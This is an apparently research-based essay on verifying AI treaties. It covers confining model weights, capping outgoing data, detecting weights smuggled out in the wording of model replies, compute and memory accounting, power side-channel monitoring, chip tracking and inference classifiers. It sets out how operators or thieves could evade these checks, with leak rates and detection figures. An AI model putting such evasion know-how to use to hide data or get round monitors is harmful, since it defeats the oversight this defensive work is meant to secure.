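*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) provides an economic argument for the view that a few hidden copies do little harm. Suppose that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and that developers improve results by using 100 times as much computation when they run the model (inference). Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost if the model were used on anything like the scale of leading models. Stolen weights would then be worth less to the thief, and public weights would be less useful and less dangerous.

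This argument is strong for large-scale use but much weaker for a user who needs only a few answers. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, a server that took one minute per answer would take an hour and 40 minutes. That delay would ruin a service with a million customers but make little difference to a weapons programme.

Harmful projects vary enormously in how much inference they need. Suppose one server generates 1,000 tokens a second, though the actual rate depends on the model and on how many requests the server handles at once.

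| Use | Tokens | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|
| 500 technical questions, with answers of 5,000 tokens | 2.5 million | 42 minutes |
| A million social media posts of 50 tokens | 50 million | 14 hours |
| One day's work by 10,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second | 43 billion | 500 days |

Only the agents need mass inference. A state that wanted to run 10,000 of them at once, to do secret research or watch its whole population, would need about 500 servers (4,000 chips). Baker and colleagues address projects of this scale. A verifier checking compliance with a rule against such projects could tolerate a few hidden servers.

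Fraud and propaganda also depend on volume, but they need little hardware. Puri took real campaigns, including automated posting about Brexit, divided them into text, image and audio tasks, and measured the computation involved on an older chip, the V100. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, provided more computing power than his highest estimate for any campaign. He didn't measure whether the campaigns would succeed, and he concedes that models of the size he assumed, under 30 billion parameters, may not yet be good enough. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures took more computation than any of the campaigns, so a regulator couldn't stop such campaigns by tightening limits on computing power without also blocking a lot of legitimate work.

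A weapons project might need even less inference. A biologist who already has a laboratory and most of the necessary knowledge might need only a few good answers to get past the steps they are stuck on. Scher and Thiergart expect that effective violations will usually take many queries, so they conclude that a classifier could miss most forbidden queries and still expose the violator. If it catches each one with a probability of 5%, its chance of missing all of them is 0.95^200, or less than 1 in 20,000, for 200 queries, but 77% for five. The argument therefore depends on how many queries the project needs, and it applies only to copies that run the classifier, which a hidden copy need not do.

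Nobody knows how many good answers a weapons project would need. Answers don't provide materials or laboratory skill, and a beginner might need help through many failed attempts. But one server could write even 5,000 long answers in about seven hours. Asking more questions makes a project easier for a classifier to catch but adds little to the hardware it needs.

Some hidden copies are less worrying because they add nothing to what is already public. If a public model can answer the same questions, a weapons maker has no need to steal a private one. Finding every copy therefore matters most for private models with dangerous abilities that no public model has, and only until public models catch up.

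## Can the weights be kept where they can be watched?

A verifier who can't find hidden copies of a model may be able to stop anyone from making them. Scher and Thiergart consider this the most promising way to meet the first condition, knowing every running copy. The developer would keep the model's weights in the data centre where it trained them, or in a few others, and the verifier would register and monitor those sites. If the weights never leave, every running copy is at a site the verifier monitors. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this approach as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop.

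They think the method is straightforward apart from the security, which has to be very good and probably needs continuous monitoring. The security also has to protect against the developer itself.

### An inventory that starts with training

Confinement has to start before training ends, because usable weights already exist by then. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that they can resume training after a fault, and a late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model.

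*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) suggests recording the hash of every checkpoint in a "model ledger". The ledger combines them into a single hash, which changes if anyone alters or removes an entry. Whenever a server loads a model, it hashes the weights and checks whether the result is in the ledger. Other machines keep their own lists of the hashes they have encountered, so a thief would have to break into many machines at once to falsify the record. To connect the ledger to the training run, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the verifier re-run parts of the training and compare the final hash with the hash of the weights in use.

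The ledger lists only the checkpoints that someone registered. Rinberg and colleagues describe several ways other copies could leak. A developer with valid credentials could upload a checkpoint to outside storage, or a fine-tuning job could save intermediate weights in a folder that everyone on the cluster can read. An intruder could also copy a backup. If the backup is encrypted, the intruder needs only a key, which is a tiny amount of data, to open it.

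An unregistered copy of a model is a much smaller problem if it can't leave the building. The verifier then only has to account for what the chips in that building are running, so preventing copies from leaving matters more than keeping a perfect list of them.

### A cap on outgoing data

The simplest control on a network exit is a limit on how much data can pass through it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The cap doesn't need to recognise weights, so disguising them doesn't help. At 10 GB a day, the 1 TB file of a model like Kimi K2.5 would take 100 days to leave, and the 247 GB compressed version would take 25.

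Any cap on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' answers. 1,000 servers sending about 4 KB a second each would send nearly 350 GB a day. If the cap allows for all of that, a thief who took over the whole flow could send out 1 TB in three days.

Text compresses much better than weights, so a site can compress its answers and lower the cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests putting the most capable models behind the strictest caps. Such a model would send only very short answers to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model would write the customer's full reply.

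*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much stricter arrangement. The developer's network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The enclaves run only tested and signed software. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights, and any transfer too large to send under that limit has to travel on an encrypted disk.

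The rule about disks would help a verifier because a new copy of the model would have to arrive as a physical object, after two identifiable people had approved the transfer. But according to the standard, these limits might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The public also can't reach any part of the network, which is intended mainly for a developer that uses its models to automate its own research. A company that sells access to a model would need a less isolated system.

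### What developers claim

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a five-level scale for the security of model weights. Rinberg and colleagues summarise each level by the attackers it is likely to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
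| SL5 | The same institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

The claim for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels. A defender could only "plausibly" say that it stops the operations Thiergart and colleagues consider, which are equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

Developers' public commitments are well below that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

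Some commitments are also conditional or vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider that promises to make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", but only once its models show certain dangerous abilities. The evaluation gave the provider no credit for measurable security thresholds because the provider had none. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a lab that caps the data leaving employees' devices, but its security plan does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders or nation states.

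Less is publicly known about caps on whole data centres. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, report that the company uses such caps but don't give the limit.

The SL5 standard was still a preliminary draft in March 2026. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind it, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. That is near the end of Scher and Thiergart's range, which runs to late 2029.

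### When the operator's own state is the suspect

Even SL5 would not be enough for a treaty between rivals. RAND's scale covers outside attackers and disloyal insiders, but a government that wants a hidden copy can order loyal insiders to make one. Under the draft standard, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. The standard treats the government as a possible helper that could vet staff more thoroughly than a company can and provide better encryption equipment, but in a treaty that government would be the prover, the party whose compliance is being checked.

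Scher and Thiergart propose that the countries collaborate on the security itself. Some of the SL5 controls could be adapted for this. For example, the rule that two people approve each operation on the weights could require one from each side, and the verifier could inspect and seal the hardware that limits outgoing data. A device that only counts bits doesn't need to read them, so inspectors could check it without learning any secrets. However, foreign inspectors in the building might try to steal the weights, so the operator would have to guard against them.

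### Checking answers for hidden data

A cap still leaves room for customers' answers, and a thief who controls the server could use it to smuggle out the weights by hiding pieces of them in the wording of ordinary replies. Rinberg and colleagues developed a check for this, which relies on the fact that a model's choice of words is only partly free. At each step the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. In one common method, the server adds a random number gᵢ to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

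chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ/T + gᵢ,

where T is a setting that controls how varied the text is. The random numbers come from a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen.

The check has three steps:

1. A gateway logs every prompt and reply, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample and runs each prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model. It needs only a single pass to get the scores at every position, which is much cheaper than writing the reply again.
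3. A scoring method called Token-DiFR measures how far each token departs from the one the seed prescribes, and estimates how likely it is that harmless differences in rounding caused the departure.

Rounding matters because chips add numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are, which slightly changes the scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change the winner. It happened at about 2% of positions in the experiments, and a thief who wants to avoid detection can hide data only there. If two tokens are acceptable at 2% of positions and only one everywhere else, the average capacity is

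0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token,

compared with about 16 bits if the thief could choose any token in the vocabulary. This is a simplification, and the researchers warn that a thief might find prompts that produce more near-ties.

The researchers tested the check on four public models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, a Qwen1.5 model and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from real conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. The researchers calculated the most information that any thief could send using tokens the check would accept, rather than guessing how a thief would behave. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this was under 0.5% of what a thief could send without the check, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A version compressed to a quarter of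 that size would take only about 50 days.

The paper's one-day estimate for an unprotected theft depends on a traffic figure whose unit is unclear. The paper gives the figure as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits. That would be 125 GB a day, and the theft would take eight days. The estimate works if the researchers meant gigabytes, and another of their calculations does assume 1 TB a day.

The other unclear figure is the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives it as 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. At 1%, an honest 500-token reply would contain five flagged tokens on average, while at 0.01% only about one such reply in twenty would contain any. The paper's plots show the rate in percent, so the abstract may be missing a percent sign, but the paper has no table of results to confirm which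 figure is right.

The verification server only needs to check a random sample of replies. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

The guarantee holds only if the log is complete, the verification server is trustworthy, the choice of samples is unpredictable, and the thief has no other way to send data, such as varying the timing of replies. A company defending itself against an intruder can try to meet these conditions. Under a treaty, the suspected party would own the equipment, so the verifier would need control of the gateway and the verification server. That server also holds the weights, so it would have to stay inside the confined site.

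### Testing continuously

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave each operator to set the threshold for an alarm. A patient thief might never make any single reply look very suspicious. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) therefore looked for a way to combine weak evidence from many replies.

They began by turning the earlier rule into an alarm that goes off at the first token rated dangerous. It went off within 250 replies for at least 98% of honest streams, but it never went off for a simulated thief who didn't know the seed. The earlier paper hadn't proposed using its rule this way, but the result shows that good scores for individual tokens don't guarantee a usable alarm.

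Counting mismatches wouldn't work either, because between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one, depending on the model. The new method also considers how wide each mismatch is, meaning how far the second-placed token was behind the one the seed prescribed. A wide mismatch is harder to blame on rounding. The researchers use replies from a trusted server to calculate q, an upper estimate of how often an honest reply contains a mismatch of at least a given width. The evidence starts at 1, and after each new reply the method multiplies it by

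1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ controls how strongly each reply counts, and the method sets it using earlier replies only. If the server is honest, the evidence doesn't grow on average, so it is unlikely ever to become large. The method runs this calculation for seven widths and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Under the researchers' assumptions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues.

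The researchers tested two kinds of thief: one who doesn't know the seed, and one who does and so can hide data more carefully. For each setting, they built 1,000 streams of 250 replies.

| Model | Thief without the seed: median replies before alarm | Thief with the seed, slowest rate tested | Thief with the seed, fastest rate tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% caught at 0.007 bits per token | 100% caught at 0.036 |
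| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% caught at 0.010 | 1.7% caught at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% caught at 0.010 | 100% caught at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% caught at 0.007 | 0% caught at 0.030 |

When the thief did not have the seed, the method detected the theft in every stream, and it flagged no honest streams. An operator therefore has good reason to keep the seed off the server that generates the replies, although this requires a special design and may fail if an intruder takes over the whole system.

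Rinberg and colleagues reported their main result for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same model on which the thief with the seed always escaped detection. But the theft would be slow. At 0.03 bits per token, 1,000 servers each writing 1,000 tokens a second would take about eight years to leak 1 TB, or two years to leak the 247 GB version.

At the same rate, however, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 replies of 500 tokens, and a thief could use it to open an encrypted backup taken earlier. An operator therefore has to keep its keys away from the servers that answer customers.

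These results come from only 250 test replies per model, which the researchers resampled to make the streams. The limit on false alarms holds only while the prompts, hardware and software stay similar to those used for calibration. Calibration also needs a period when the server is known to be trustworthy, which a verifier who distrusts the operator from the start might never have. The thief faces a limitation too, because the simulated attacks require an API that reports the probabilities of alternative tokens, and some leading APIs don't.

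### Weights that only certain chips can decrypt

Scher and Thiergart also consider encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them. A copy of the file would then be useless without an approved chip, so the file could be moved freely. The verifier would track these chips instead of guarding a few buildings, and the developer could serve the model from many more places.

They object that the chips may not be secure enough. A chip has to hold the weights decrypted while it computes with them, and anyone who extracts them once can run the model anywhere. Thiergart and colleagues list what a secure AI chip would need, including a key that the surrounding computer can't read, memory that the chip itself can protect from outside access, encrypted links to other chips and protection against tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor to protect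 their memory, and commercial chipmakers don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. A 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, doesn't rely on the main processor for this protection, but new hardware features take years to reach production.

The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes hardware protection for weights as a way to run models where trusted execution environments aren't secure enough. Encrypting the weights in hardware would be much more useful against an outside thief than against the state that operates the chips, because the state can take them apart in its own laboratories. The model would also have to be trained on such chips, since otherwise the developer would already have an unencrypted copy.

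### Holding back one layer

Scher and Thiergart's other alternative, which they call speculative, is to keep a small part of the model at a monitored site. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Users could run nearly all the layers on their own machines but would have to send intermediate results to the site, which would compute the missing layer and return the output. Nobody could run the model without contacting the site, so the verifier would know about all inference without having to find the other machines.

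This would be slow because the model needs each token before it can start on the next, so a 1,000-token answer requires 1,000 exchanges with the site. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the answer takes 50 seconds longer. The site would also receive long lists of numbers instead of text, so the people running it could tell that somebody was using the model but not necessarily for what.

The more serious problem is that the missing layer has to be very hard to reproduce. In every exchange, the user sees the layer's output for a particular input, and with enough examples the user could train a replacement. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues retrained individual layers from scratch to test their provenance method, so the threat is realistic. The user could then run the whole model without the site, and the verifier would see only that the requests had stopped.

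### Copies that already exist

Confinement does nothing about copies made before it began. If an employee took a checkpoint home a month before the inspectors arrived, a cap on outgoing data can't bring it back, and checking the model's replies won't reveal it. For models already in use, a verifier would have to rely on the developer's old access logs to show that no copies had left. Confinement works much better for models that developers haven't yet trained, provided the verifier is present from the start of training.

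Guarding the weights also doesn't stop others from building a similar model. Rinberg and colleagues note that training a model on another's outputs requires no break-in and needs entirely different defences, such as limits on how much each customer can ask. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research and software too, because a rival could use them to develop comparable models.

As developers release better models, an old hidden copy loses most of its commercial value. Its usefulness for a weapons project doesn't decline in the same way, because a model that can answer a technical question today can still answer it in ten years.

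## Can undeclared copies be found through the chips they need?

Every running copy needs chips, and chips are easier to count than copies. A hidden copy has to run either on chips the verifier already knows about or on undeclared chips. To catch it, the verifier has to account for everything the known chips do and find any undeclared ones.

The examples below use the same server as before, with eight H200 chips that together hold a 1 TB model and generate 1,000 tokens a second. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 such servers.

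### Accounting for chip time and memory

Compute accounting works by subtraction:

unexplained chip time = total chip time − chip time used by verified declared work.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this as medium and thought it would take less than a year to develop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the operator produces a receipt for each workload and shows that the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity.

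The declared amounts may be wrong. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations may take 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use that third of the chips' work for something else. Baker and colleagues list such inflated claims among the attacks a verifier must guard against.

Inference makes the subtraction harder because demand rises and falls. If the chips at the 100,000-chip site spend 20% of their time waiting for customers, the unexplained time is equivalent to 2,500 servers running full-time. The operator could fill the idle time with work that the verifier can check, or switch chips off under supervision, but both cost money.

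Memory limits hidden copies more tightly than chip time does, because a copy that answers one question a day needs as much memory for its weights as one that runs constantly. The server in the example has 1,128 GB of memory. If the declared model takes up 1,000 GB and its conversations another 100 GB, the remaining 28 GB can't hold a second model of that size, but it might hold a small add-on that removes the declared model's safeguards.

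The verifier also has to confirm that the memory contains what the operator claims. Cankaya's MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes memory challenges, in which the verifier asks for unpredictable pieces of data and times the reply. A server reads its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds but takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds to fetch data from another server, so a slow reply suggests that the data is elsewhere.

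The verifier can check for hidden models by filling the server's whole memory with random data and then asking for random pieces of it. If the operator keeps a 250 GB compressed model on the server, 22% of the random data won't fit. Twenty requests would then have a 99% chance of including a missing piece.

In principle, this could detect a single copy on a single server. But as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments on filling memory. Filling the memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours, during which they couldn't serve customers. Between checks, the operator could reload a hidden model in minutes.

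### One request through MIRI's design

Cankaya's main proposal monitors the cables instead. He designed it for rival governments that don't trust each other's chips, and published it to invite criticism. Nobody has built the full system. It assumes that guards and sensors stop the operator from communicating with the servers except through the monitored cables. One request would pass through it as follows:

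1. The request reaches a group of servers through an optical cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, which is a device on the cable, copies everything that passes, including file transfers and maintenance traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in batches and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter gives the operator an identical copy of what the tap sends.
3. The operator computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has leaked nothing. It keeps the record, along with a manifest stating which hashes belong to which files and requests.
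4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including the ones that cover this request. The challenge travels over a one-way link into an isolated room in the operator's building.
5. The operator supplies the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation. At least three computers check these separately: one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each compares the traffic with the hashes, runs the request again and screens the result for violations.
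6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree that nothing is wrong, only the challenged hashes leave the room. If they find a violation, the result can identify the suspicious hashes without revealing the data.

An operator that can't produce traffic matching a hash fails the challenge outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, or the computers' answers differ from each other, the two sides investigate, since the cause may be a technical fault.

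A hidden copy inside the monitored group would send its answers through the same cable, so the operator would have to explain them. The operator could attribute them to the declared model, but rerunning that model wouldn't produce the same text, so a single reply could expose the copy if the verifier picked it. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the site. But a hidden copy may produce a much smaller share of the traffic. The 12,500 servers in the example write about a billion 1,000-token replies a day. A busy hidden copy on one of them would write 0.008% of these, and the verifier would need about 37,500 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If the copy wrote only 500 replies that day, 37,500 checks would have a 2% chance of finding one, while five million would have a 92% chance. Cankaya expects an automated system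 to screen millions of workloads a day, so it could plausibly detect a copy that writes only a few hundred replies a day.

### Answers hidden in permitted traffic

These figures assume that the operator can't hide one message inside another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four others, describes a gateway that makes this harder. The gateway sits at the data centre's boundary, where outside traffic has already been decrypted.

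Network packets have spare fields in which an operator could hide data, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. Each side's device commits to a number, then both reveal theirs and the gateway combines them, so neither side can choose the result alone. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can carry a message. Finally, it hashes the contents for the verifier. Glass splitters let each side check the other's devices, so they don't need a processor that both trust.

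The researchers simulated the gateway in software but built no hardware. The simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 Gbit/s, over 2,500 times as much. They point to existing devices that do parts of the gateway's job at full speed, and think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide data in the wording of the model's replies. The researchers estimate that the operator could hide 0.1 bits in each token without being caught when the computation is repeated. A site with 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 Mbit/s. That is the worst case, in which the operator controls every reply, but a hidden copy needs far less bandwidth. At 4 bytes per token, 500 technical answers of 5,000 tokens each total 80 Mbit, which would take two seconds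 to leak at that rate.

Other channels are much slower. An operator could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures, but sending the same answers at that rate would take more than 200 years. The priority is therefore to close the channel in the wording, which requires inference that the verifier can reproduce exactly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for this in 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed.

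Operators could also bypass the gateway by sending signals through radio waves or power lines. Cankaya thinks pushing such channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits a second, a 1 TB model would take about 250 years to steal, but the 500 answers would take only 22 hours to send. Defences that protect the weights may therefore fail to reveal a small hidden copy.

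The gateway also can't detect work whose results never leave the site, such as a hidden copy that helps design the operator's next model. Cankaya's later draft narrows this gap by putting taps around groups of a few hundred chips.

### Measuring power and current

The verifier could also measure the electricity that chips use, since every operation costs energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how much hidden work a reading of total energy would fail to rule out. If declared work uses a share h of a chip's capacity, the limit is

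β(h) = the smaller of s × h + b and (1 − h) × γ.

Here β is the hidden work as a share of the chip's capacity. The first expression is the limit set by energy, where s reflects the uncertainty in the energy used by declared work and b the uncertainty in the chip's idle power, both relative to the energy used by hidden work. The second is the limit set by time, where γ is how much faster the hidden work runs than the declared work. More declared work loosens the energy limit but leaves less time for hidden work.

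The researchers measured these quantities on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip. Declared 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, depending mainly on the data. Hidden 8-bit operations took as little as 0.51 picojoules and could run twice as fast. Therefore

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.1,

while b was about 0.26 and γ was 2. The worst case is h = 0.42, where β = 1.16. In other words, a chip that spends 42% of its time on declared work could fill the rest with hidden work, and the energy reading might still look honest.

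This worst case assumes that everything favours the operator at once. A schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work hid at least 41% of capacity. If the verifier could repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit on hidden capacity could fall to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 chips, that would still equal the work of about 740 servers. On a single server, a copy that used less than about 6% of capacity could go unnoticed. The measurements came from the chip's own energy counter, so results from an external meter may differ.

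Rapid changes in the current reveal more about a chip's work than the total does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took five-second recordings. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The program detected three of them at least 99% of the time, after learning from examples of the other disguises. It detected the fourth, which mixed small updates to the model with ordinary inference, 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a check for the brief drop in power during each update raised this to at least 98%.

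This could help find a hidden copy, perhaps within seconds, on a chip that was supposed to be idle or running a physics simulation. But on a chip declared for inference, the hidden copy's work would also count as inference, which is permitted there.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead had the verifier record the declared work and treat anything unlike it as suspicious. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. A program learned what these looked like from one set of recordings, and he used a second set to choose the alarm threshold. Neither set included the hidden work, which was model training disguised in five ways.

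The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though over eight of those hours were idle.

The method depends heavily on the recordings, as Kimpson showed by changing them.

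| Recordings | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| All declared work included | All 188 episodes caught | One, while idle |
| Only answer-writing included | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of the 188 episodes | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Idle time used to set the threshold, but not to learn what is normal | All 188 episodes missed | None |
| 18 windows of training added to the 340 that set the threshold | Hardest disguise never flagged | Fewer than before |

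The last two failures are more dangerous because nothing alerts the verifier. Kimpson recommends watching the operator while making the recordings, spreading them over several days, and later running known training to test the alarm. But this test can mislead, because with the 18 extra windows the program still flagged ordinary training while missing the hardest disguise.

All the hidden AI work in these tests was training, so the smallest hidden inference operation the method could detect is unknown. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the recordings, the program flagged all the prompt-reading, so it can tell some kinds of inference apart. But a hidden copy would also read prompts and write answers, and its current might look much like the declared model's. The test model was also about 6,000 times smaller than Kimi K2.5.

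*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the approach to whole data centres, using simulated power readings. Its method is meant to detect training running alongside inference, so it offers no way to find one hidden inference copy among many declared ones.

### Why slower links don't stop inference

Limits on the connections between groups of chips mainly restrict training, because inference needs to send much less data. Suppose each group's outside link is capped at 1 Gbit/s. Sending a 2 TB set of updates for a trillion-parameter model would take about four and a half hours, and 1,000 such exchanges would take six months. The same link could carry the text from more than 31,000 inference servers.

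To prevent a model like Kimi K2.5 from running, the verifier would have to isolate the chips in groups of fewer than eight, which would also prevent much legitimate use. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication are also weakening controls on training. Link limits are useful for other AI rules, but they can miss a hidden inference operation of any size if it consists of separate servers.

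### Restrictions built into the chips

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to check or limit what the chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes using these processors to confirm that a deployed model has passed required tests and has its safeguards in place. The verifier could then rely on the processors instead of a list of copies, but only if nearly all suitable chips had one.

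Coverage would be far from complete at first because the chips already in use don't have such a processor. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips escaped the restrictions, they could fill about 25,000 eight-chip servers. A working FlexHEG could stop operations as small as a single request on its own chip, but it could stop nothing on a chip without one.

Rival governments would also have to trust the processor. Cankaya argues against prioritizing this, because an attacker can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. He writes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. FlexHEG therefore seems more promising for domestic regulation, where a government may be willing to trust the manufacturer,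 than for a treaty between rivals.

### Tracking chips and searching for hidden sites

None of the methods above can find a copy on undeclared chips. A verifier could track new chips starting at the factory, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

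Tracking follows individual chips, so in principle it could reveal that the eight chips for one server were missing. But as models need fewer chips, stealing a few in transit becomes more useful. Tracking also doesn't cover untraced chips already in circulation.

A location check can show whether a registered chip is still roughly where it should be. The verifier sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away. A chip that doesn't reply may be hidden, broken or switched off. Even a correct reply doesn't show which model the chip is running.

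Inspectors could find a single server if they knew which room to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 100 kW. Inspecting them all would take 10 to 30 years at 1,000 visits a year. Even that could miss a server, because one with eight chips draws only about 10 kW and needn't be in a data centre.

A verifier can narrow the search by looking for buildings with unusual cooling or electricity use. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but may need a row of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Smaller AI sites lack this sign. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but their pictures also show only the outside of buildings, and the suspected state can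 close its airspace.

Electricity records are less specific. Data centres tend to use a lot of power steadily, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A hidden inference site that runs only occasionally might not show this pattern.

The table converts these limits into numbers of eight-chip servers. The last three rows use Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

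| Method | Requirement | Smallest inference operation it could plausibly notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Access to factories and shipments | One server, from its missing chips |
| Location checks | Registered chips with secure keys | One chip that has moved or stopped replying |
| Inspections | Knowing where to look | One server |
| Satellite images | None from the suspected state | About 1,250 servers |
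| Aerial images | Access to airspace | About 1,250 servers; perhaps 125 |
| Electricity records | Help from the power company | Perhaps 125 servers, but with many innocent matches |

Even some large operations fall below the satellite limit. The 10,000 agents in the earlier example would need about 500 servers, or 4,000 chips. Spreading the chips over several buildings or disguising the cooling equipment would make the operation even harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten rate all three search methods as only partly effective against a concealed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective against smaller ones.

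They also point out that if every new chip were tracked successfully, the search for hidden sites would be needed only at the start of an agreement, because no more chips could reach those sites afterwards. But any server the search missed could keep running its copy for as long as its chips lasted.

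## How can it be shown that oversight ran on every request?

A verifier who knows every running copy still has to confirm that each one runs with the required oversight, because an operator can account for all its servers and yet send some requests around the safety measure.

### A classifier that one country writes and another runs

For a treaty between rival states, Scher and Thiergart suggest an inference classifier similar to the content filters that AI companies already run beside their models. Country X writes the classifier, and country Y must run it on all of its models' inputs and outputs. Y's requests may contain state secrets, so the classifier reports very little to X, for example only "permitted" or "not permitted". A committee from several countries could then examine the flagged requests on computers with no network connection.

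In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a good classifier would cost less than 10% as much to run as the model itself. At the site with 12,500 eight-chip servers from the earlier examples, that would mean fewer than 1,250 more servers. The cost may fall even without a treaty, because AI companies also want cheap and accurate classifiers for their own use. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of the classifier itself as medium and expected it to take one to two years.

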